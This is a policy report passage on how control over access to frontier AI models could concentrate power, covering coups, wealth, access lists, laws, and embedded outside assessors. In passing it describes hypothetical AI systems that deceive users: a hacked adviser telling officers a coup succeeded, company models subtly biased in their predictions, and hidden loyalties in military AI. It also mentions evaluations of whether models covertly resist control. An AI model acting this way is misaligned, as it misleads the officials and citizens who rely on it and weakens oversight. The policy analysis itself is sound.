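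Access can also narrow within a company. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that many employees of AI companies could use models with few safety restrictions, while the public got more limited versions some months later. As models become more dangerous, a company may restrict its own staff's use of them. But a chief executive could demand an exception to work faster, and a head of government could demand one for national security. If AI also replaces the researchers, few people will be left who know what the best model can do and could warn others.

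Whether a coup succeeds depends heavily on what people expect each other to do. Suppose a country has ten battalion commanders, and each would resist a coup if the others did but would stand aside if it seemed certain to succeed. If plotters hack the army's communications and convince each commander that the other nine have joined, none of them will resist, even though none supported the coup. Forethought describes a similar scenario in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack the adviser so that it tells every officer at once that the coup has already succeeded.

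Such a deception is hard to sustain because commanders have other ways to find out what is going on. When officers seized the Spanish parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television to order the armed forces to support the constitution, and the coup collapsed within a day. Plotters today would have to block or falsify information from broadcasters, telephones and social media as well as the army's own network.

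A broader objection is that mature democracies hardly ever experience even an attempted coup, although Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Soldiers in mature democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought's main reply is that AI could replace the soldiers. This is a good reply where military AI obeys the wrong person, but it doesn't apply to someone who has only the best model and faces a human army. That person would have to deceive or persuade the soldiers, or secretly build a robot force, which would require factories and far more advanced technology.

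Exclusive access could more plausibly help a leader who is already in office. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now decline more often through elected executives expanding their powers than through classic coups. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, a head of state takes personal control of the country's best AI. He uses it to win elections by large margins, watch his opponents and find laws under which to prosecute them. He then stages a cyberattack on his own country, blames a foreign enemy and declares an emergency. By then few people can oppose him, and he dissolves parliament without needing robot soldiers.

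Some parts of this are already visible. The UK AI Security Institute found in June 2026 that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers, and Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability. But the general public can also use highly persuasive models, and OpenAI offered selected defenders a comparable hacking tool within a month. Forethought's argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, but nobody has shown that any system could plan and carry out the takeover of a state, or that any developer is far enough ahead of all its competitors to try it.

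### Wealth that influences or bypasses institutions

AI could also make a few people rich enough to gain political power without a coup. Amodei compares their likely fortunes with that of the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, the richest American of the late nineteenth century. Rockefeller's wealth reached about 2 per cent of US annual output, equivalent to about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion in January 2026, mostly from businesses other than AI. Amodei thinks AI and chip companies could eventually take in about $3 trillion a year and be worth $30 trillion. A founder with a 5 per cent share of that value would have $1.5 trillion, or about 5 per cent of current US annual output.

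Money on this scale could buy political influence in familiar ways, such as campaign donations, lobbying and the purchase of news organisations. 80,000 Hours describes a new way, in which a company lobbies each member of Congress individually and offers money and superhuman AI help with the next campaign. The AI help might be worth more than the money if the candidate's opponent could not rent a comparable model, but the opponent can get similar help as long as several companies sell good models to anyone.

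Institutions could also become irrelevant while continuing to operate. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours sets in the early 2030s, an AI company called Apex supplies the US government with security systems, data analysis and advice. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor. A government council's economic models predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the president drops the idea without having been bribed or threatened. The systems behind the prediction run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased towards the company, but officials have no AI good enough to detect the bias.

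Voters can respond to great wealth with taxes and regulation, as Americans did in Rockefeller's time. He was the richest man in the country, but he could not prevent the Supreme Court from ordering the break-up of his company, Standard Oil, in 1911, or stop a 1913 constitutional amendment allowing a federal income tax. Modern democracies also have competition authorities and public broadcasters, and many strictly limit campaign spending.

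*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) rejects this optimism, arguing that free elections have always been compatible with great inequalities of wealth and influence, and that expecting democracies to restrain AI companies is "simply delusional". The history of Standard Oil shows that this is overstated. Drago and Laine make a more careful case, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which found that large reductions in inequality came from wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues, and rarely from deliberate policy. But a democracy can protect itself without making incomes equal, as long as it stops the richest people from dictating its decisions.

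The reforms of Rockefeller's time also came when industry needed millions of workers, who could strike as well as vote. If AI did most of the work, voters would have less economic influence to win such reforms. The danger from wealth is therefore greatest if citizens' labor has already lost much of its value.

Amodei sees early signs of the problem in technology companies' reluctance to criticise the US government and in the government's opposition to AI regulation. He argues that politicians and the companies share a financial interest in avoiding limits because data centers account for much of US growth. That shared interest is real, although Amodei's own company benefits when the public sees it as more principled than its competitors. The companies' silence is harder to interpret, because they could be seeking influence or they could be afraid. The government's treatment of Anthropic in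 2026 suggests that fear plays a large part, since the company had billions in revenue and still could not stop the government from taking its best products off the market in an evening.

Refusing customers usually costs a company money, so control over access adds to the danger that a company's wealth poses to democracy mainly when the company is so rich, or so important to the state, that it can afford to turn customers away.

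### Access as a reward and a punishment

An elected government could use its control over access to frontier models against domestic opponents. Suppose it decides, for security reasons, which organisations may use each new model during its first six months. A newspaper that uses AI to search leaked documents applies for access and gets no answer, while a broadcaster friendly to the government gets access in a week. The newspaper suspects political bias but can't prove it, because the government has published no criteria. Other newspapers notice, and some soften their coverage of the government before they apply.

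A government can use access to a model against its critics only if it controls who gets the model, the model is much better than the alternatives, and the reasons for a refusal are hard to check. US officials largely met the first and third conditions in 2026, when they reportedly helped choose the early users of new models under a framework that they had not published by September. A judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic, but the retaliation was a refusal to buy the company's products. No one has shown that officials denied a model to a newspaper, university or political party because of its views.

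The second condition is still only weakly met. The newspaper in the example could use an older frontier model, or an open-weight one about six months behind, and either would search documents well. Losing access to the strongest models would hurt a computer security company much more, since its customers want protection against the newest attacks. An executive could therefore pressure some industries now by withholding AI, but could not yet silence the press that way.

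An executive that keeps the best AI for itself could also use it against its opponents. Forethought points out that governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Suppose a tax office can carry out 10,000 audits a year, and the main opposition party has 50,000 donors. If AI makes an audit ten times cheaper, the office can carry out 100,000 a year and include every donor. Each audit might be lawful, and only the choice of targets would be an abuse.

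A shortage of staff has also protected people from surveillance that the law may not prohibit. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record all conversations in public places. In the past no agency could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and estimate each citizen's loyalty.

Courts are the main protection against an executive that abuses its control over access. In 2026 they blocked most of the measures against Anthropic, but the June order ended before any judge ruled on it. Anthropic could also afford to sue in two courts at once. A local newspaper that lost access to a model for the month before an election would get little help from a judgment months later.

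Using access to reward and punish requires the least progress in AI, because a president can leave a critic off an access list without help from a superhuman AI. It also has the most direct evidence, though that evidence comes from one country in one year. If the frontier premium grows, exclusion will become a serious punishment for many more organisations.

### Governments and companies as threats

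Amodei considers AI companies less dangerous than democratic governments because companies lack a state's legitimacy, police and army. A company that built weapons or spied on a whole population would usually be breaking the law and would attract suspicion. But it could use its products to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, which would be much harder to notice. Amodei heads an AI company, so he has an interest in directing attention to governments, though he also says AI companies deserve a lot of scrutiny.

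Amodei fears AI-powered dictatorship and responds to the objection that nuclear weapons would deter a conqueror. He argues that powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or disable warning systems, and that during a takeover through surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment to threaten nuclear war. Nuclear weapons also would not protect citizens whose own government had turned against them.

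The other objection is that people can build defences, such as drones against drones and better computer security against hackers. Amodei replies that these defences will work only if the defenders have access to AI of about the same strength. A balance between powerful states does not protect ordinary people, because each state could still oppress its own population even if none could conquer the others. Citizens are protected only if courts, legislatures, journalists and opposition parties can also use strong models.

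### The limits of law and competition

Companies remain subject to law however good their models are. A government can prosecute a company's directors, fine the company, break it up or take over its buildings, and its data centers need land, permits and electricity. A law against cutting off hospitals or tax offices would make it risky for a domestic supplier to threaten to do so, but in most countries a company can legally stop serving a customer when the contract allows it. 80,000 Hours also warns that events may move too fast for officials to follow, and that a company may hide what its best models can do.

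Competition also limits each company's power, because a political party can switch developers if one refuses to serve it or tries to slant the answers it gets. 80,000 Hours accepts that strong competition could keep AI's benefits widely spread, and gives other reasons why power might stay distributed. Automated research might produce only a small lead. People who want to seize power might also fear that an AI they don't fully control would turn on them. And almost everyone who has power now, including voters and the press, has a reason to resist a newcomer who tries to take it.

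These protections work much better against companies than against the government that regulates them. The government enforces the laws companies must obey, and one order can stop all of them from serving a critic. Protection against the government depends on judges, legislators and voters, and sometimes on a company willing to refuse government demands. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and lethal weapons gave the public a chance to debate those limits.

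AI progresses quickly between elections. If the useful work that frontier models can do doubles every year, a president will control models that can do 16 times as much at the end of a four-year term as at the start. Voters can still remove a leader who has abused this power, as long as the election is fair.

Whether democratic checks can contain the power of those who control AI depends partly on whether people can reverse a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* classifies a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have lost every realistic way to regain it. Nothing that companies or governments did with access in 2026 came close to that. Public criticism, negotiation or a court reversed most of it within months, so existing checks contained most of the abuses that became public. Those checks are much less certain to contain a leader with far better AI than the courts, the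 press and the opposition have, and the abuses of 2026 did not test that case.

### Elections without control

A country that depends on foreign models faces a different problem, because the people with power over it are not accountable to its voters. In the invented case at the start of this report, voters could have removed the finance minister who gave up the tax bill, but not the company director who made the threat or the foreign president who might have ordered it. The country would still have had fair elections, free newspapers and independent courts, but its parliament would have lost the power to set a tax.

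A country could also lose control of public decisions without anyone threatening it. *The Last Vote* (2025) warns that governments which adopt a few companies' models for public services may hand important decisions to unaccountable private bodies. Suppose a welfare ministry uses a foreign model to assess disability claims. The developer releases a new version that interprets medical evidence more strictly, and the ministry rejects 5 per cent more claims. Parliament has not changed the law, and the minister may not know why the results have changed. The ministry could test each version before adopting it, but only if it has the staff and the developer keeps the old version running.

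Small countries have long had to make decisions under foreign pressure. Members of the European Union accept common rules, and countries that borrow from the International Monetary Fund often have to cut spending. Most people still consider these countries democracies. But a government usually signs a treaty or loan agreement in public, and its parliament can debate the terms. A threat to withdraw access to a model can be private, and a minister who gives in has good reason to keep it secret.

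The laws and company policies that protect citizens of the producer country may not protect foreigners. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about mass surveillance of Americans, and its terms had allowed foreign intelligence work. A US agency could use Claude to analyse the data of a German or a Kenyan, who cannot vote in American elections and has weaker rights in American courts than an American does.

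Foreign companies and governments have worked together to damage a democracy before. In 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president after his land reform took property from the United Fruit Company, an American company that dominated the country's banana trade. Historians disagree about how much the company's interests mattered compared with Washington's fear of communism. No comparable case is known for frontier AI, but a country that depends on foreign AI is more exposed to this kind of pressure than the United States is, because a foreign government could apply it by threatening to cut off a service the country can't replace, even without superhuman AI or a coup.

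## Rules that could keep control of access from being abused

A few people decide who may use the best models, and they don't have to explain their decisions. This is why a foreign government can threaten to cut a country off and a president can leave critics off an access list. Giving everyone access would remove that power but would also give dangerous capabilities to criminals and hostile states. Restricting a model to a few trusted users keeps it from criminals but gives more power to whoever chooses the users.

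### Wide access against narrow access

Raffi Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, he argues that openness has consistently favoured the defenders of computer systems, because they outnumber attackers and coordinate better. A model that finds a flaw can also help repair it. Wide access also has a political benefit, because officials gain less from a model that courts, newspapers and opposition parties can use too.

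Krikorian's own figures suggest a limit to the security argument. By late May 2026, open-source maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported. More users would find more flaws, but the same maintainers would have to fix them, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

The case for narrow access rests on how quickly risk grows with the number of users. If each organisation with an unrestricted model has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of letting a criminal use it, the chance that at least one will do so in a given year is about 4 per cent with 40 organisations and 63 per cent with 1,000. Some capabilities are also much harder to defend against than others. Mozilla can repair a browser in days, but a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than cyber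 risks because attackers have a strong advantage.

The same reasoning can support concentrating AI development. With one or two projects, there would be fewer copies of the weights to steal, and competition would put less pressure on developers to skip safety tests. Forethought partly accepts this, advising governments to avoid a single centralised project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups. But the benefit depends on the people who run the remaining project being careful and honest, and a merger removes the competitors best placed to expose them if they are not.

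The right level of access depends on the capability, ranging from almost everyone for help with spreadsheets to almost nobody for help with designing a virus. For software flaws, it changes within months as defenders finish fixing them. Most of the proposed safeguards therefore restrict how controllers make and use decisions about access, without specifying how many people should have it.

### A law for blocking models

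Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Amodei had asked for such a law two days before his company received the June order. Under his proposal, every model trained with more than a set amount of compute would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these four kinds, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism.

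The fourth ground is loose. Almost any better model speeds up research a little, so an official with a political motive could cite this ground to delay nearly any model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Large companies can afford tests more easily than small ones, but the compute threshold would exempt most small developers, and the law would give officials power over Anthropic's own products.

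Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes a procedure in more detail. Congress would create an independent agency to review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check that specific claim against its earlier tests. It could then order a temporary remedy, but it would need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Courts could review the outcome, and the remedy would have to match the danger:

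| What the agency finds | What it can require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help for people who would misuse the model | Release on conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and controlled access while the developer fixes the problem |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

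Under these rules, officials who heard about the bypass on Friday 12 June would have had until Monday to have it independently tested before ordering anything. The remedy would have been a patch if the test had supported Anthropic's account, and both models would have stayed online, but officials could still have issued an emergency order if it had supported the government's. The 30-day limit would not have helped, because the real order lasted only 18 days.

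Critics expect industry or politicians to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is worse, because the June shutdown began with one company's private report to a cabinet secretary. He would fund the agency from the federal budget, give its leaders fixed and staggered terms, and make it publish its findings. But his claim that an agency designed this way always carries less risk of capture is too strong, because the June order affected two models, whereas a captured agency could delay every new model from every developer. Fixed terms also help only if courts enforce them. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended.

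CAISI, the government's existing testing centre, is a weak base for an independent agency. Rasser reports that it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, and that the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. According to Krikorian, the administration told it to stop publishing while it carried out the June order. A properly equipped centre would cost $84 million to $100 million a year under existing proposals, which Rasser calls trivial given the stakes and compares to the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

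In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, the main bill in Congress on access to models. It would help settle whether the government may restrict foreigners' remote use, but it doesn't provide the framework Rozenshtein wants for deciding when the government should do so. In June, Axios judged that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with Anthropic's support, but these concern transparency about safety and leave developers free to choose their customers.

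### Sharing the best models with other institutions

Forethought wants developers to share their most powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has exclusive access to them. For example, if a president cited an AI analysis to justify emergency powers, the legislature's staff or a court could examine it with an equally good model.

This gives much of the political benefit of wide access at far less risk. At the invented leak rate of 0.1 per cent a year for each holder, ten such institutions would add about one percentage point to the yearly risk, compared with roughly 60 points for a thousand companies. But the institutions need access that the executive can't withdraw. If the president's officials run the servers or grant the security clearances, they can shut the legislature out during a dispute in which it needs the model. A separate contract and budget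 would help, though an order to the developer could still override the contract.

Amodei proposes a related right for individuals. Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government may use in that action. If a tax office used AI to audit 50,000 opposition donors, each donor could prepare a reply with an equally good model, but the office would still have more data and could run many more copies of its model. The right also wouldn't help a newspaper that wanted to search leaked documents before the government had acted against it.

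Forethought says a government should buy military AI from several providers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. If one provider built a hidden loyalty into its model or threatened to stop serving the army, the army could still use the others' systems.

However, having several suppliers protects the state from companies more than it protects citizens from the state. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and lethal weapons, the Pentagon expected to get by with suppliers that had not objected. Laws that bind the government whichever model it uses would provide that protection. Amodei suggests laws that would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and stop the government from using purchased personal data for mass analysis.

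### Duties to serve customers and guarantees for allies

A non-discrimination duty would require a developer to treat similar customers alike. American law has long imposed such duties on some industries. In 1887, for example, Congress barred railways from giving any customer an undue preference. An AI version could require developers to publish their criteria for access, offer the same terms to everyone who meets them, and give each rejected applicant a reason.

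Under such a duty, Anthropic would have had to justify cutting off the coding company Windsurf. The outcome would have depended on whether the law let a developer refuse a customer because a competitor was about to buy it. Security exceptions would cause harder disputes, since a developer could write security criteria that only its favoured customers met.

A strict duty to sell to competitors could also backfire. A developer may fear distillation and keep its best model for internal use, which would treat all customers equally but let only its own staff use the model. A duty on companies also does not bind the government, which can still order them to refuse someone.

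Allies want protection against that order. As with deals that trade data centers for access, a company's promise cannot override its government. A treaty would bind the government itself, but a later law can defeat a treaty in practice. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that required customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, and the United States stopped supplying fuel. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would provide it instead, so a second supplier ultimately protected India.

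A promise to give notice before ending access may be more believable than a promise never to refuse access. In the earlier example, country B loses about 33 if it needs three months to move to another provider. If the treaty guaranteed three months' notice, B could move before its access ended and lose almost nothing. Notice helps much less against an order that covers every American developer, because B would have to use a weaker model for as long as the order lasted.

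Rasser proposes that the United States and its allies recognise each other's security reviews, so that companies would not have to repeat tests in every country. Allies would know more about the models they rely on and could better predict American decisions, but they would have no guarantee of continued access.

Publishing a model's weights gives the firmest guarantee of continued access, because neither the developer nor any government can take back the copies. Criminals could keep copies too. That risk is smallest for an older model that existing open-weight models already match, because publishing it adds little to what criminals can do. If American developers published such models, countries would have a fallback that did not depend on China's willingness to keep publishing. The companies would lose some sales, and the fallback would still be months behind the frontier.

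### Outside assessors inside the companies

Rules on access are hard to enforce if outsiders can't see how companies make decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the consulting firm Accenture. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

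| Assessor and company | What the assessor may see | What it may publish | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | Its conclusions, though Anthropic can remove sensitive details | Risks from frontier models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's, with details still unsettled | No settled standard | Model behaviour and safeguards |
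| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, though OpenAI can ask to remove confidential details | Whether models covertly resist control |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training | Findings, subject to redaction | Misbehaviour that existing tests missed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Results on released models only | Quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour |
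| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Monitoring and correcting training |

METR has already published a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto such findings. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the removal, but they cannot check its reasoning.

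OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, in which Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms ban publishing results about internal-only models, which matters for power concentration because only insiders can use those models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research's six assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance.

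In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The way evaluators are funded is another weakness. Anthropic pays Accenture, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce, by contrast, takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of compute and equipment.

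None of the published assignments includes checking whether a company chooses its users fairly. The closest is in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which says embedded evaluators can follow the decisions that govern how models are built and deployed. An assessor might therefore notice if Anthropic rejected a small security firm for commercial reasons, but has no stated duty to look. Companies could easily add that duty. Assessors would need the list of rejected applicants and the reasons for each rejection, which reveal far less about how to build a model than the training records assessors already see.

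### Three applicants for one model

Suppose an American developer finishes a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. The developer plans to admit a limited number of users for six months, and three organisations apply. One is an allied country's cyber agency, which wants to check the software that runs its power grid. Another is a competing AI developer that wants to secure its own servers. The third is a 12-person security firm that protects the opposition party's email and donor records, with an election 60 days away.

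| Rule | Allied agency | Competing developer | Opposition's contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on blocking models | No right to access | No right to access | No right to access |
| Sharing with independent bodies | No, unless the list includes foreign bodies | No | Perhaps, through the party's members of Congress |
| Right to match the government's AI | No | Only if the government acts against it | Only if the government acts against it or the party |
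| Non-discrimination duty | Yes, if the duty covers foreign customers and it meets the criteria | Yes, if it meets the criteria | Yes, if it meets the criteria |
| Treaty guarantee | Yes | No | No |
| Published weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Having governments buy AI from several suppliers does not directly help any of the three. Publishing model weights helps all three, but it also helps any criminal who wants to attack the power grid.

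The law on blocking models has the largest gap. If the agency finds a high-risk capability and orders controlled access, officials or executives must still choose the users, and the written finding about the model gives them no basis for choosing between applicants. They could refuse a contractor working for the political opposition without breaking any rule in Rasser's scheme. A statute would therefore need criteria and a right of appeal for individual applicants as well as for developers.

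The treaty and the non-discrimination duty can conflict. If the developer has room for only one more user, the treaty puts the allied agency ahead of the country's own opposition party, while the duty gives neither priority. A government might reasonably favour the power grid, since a successful attack on it could endanger lives. But officials could also use an ally's claim as an excuse to keep the contractor waiting.

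A competitor that has a legitimate need to use a model to secure its servers could also use the model's answers to train its own model, which is known as distillation. The developer could allow the security work and slow distillation by capping use. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, so a cap of 100 million tokens a month would allow a good deal of security work while making distillation on that scale take more than three years. The developer would have to watch for extra accounts opened to get around the cap, and it should apply the same cap to other users with the same needs.

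The 12-person contractor is the hardest case, because a neutral rule can still disadvantage it. If every user must have guarded offices and a large security team, the governing party's contractor, a big defence company, qualifies and the small firm does not. Supervised access would help, because the firm could bring its client party's software to a secure site, where the developer's staff would run the model and return only a list of flaws and repairs. The party would have to trust the developer with its code, so an outside assessor should be able to check what the developer does with it.

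How quickly officials decide matters as much as the criteria they use. If they take 30 days to answer, the contractor has 30 days left to make repairs, and a three-month appeal is useless. Rasser's rule that an order lapses when officials miss a deadline could work for applications too, so that officials couldn't keep an applicant out by failing to reply. If the contractor received no written reason for refusal within, say, ten days, it would automatically get supervised access.
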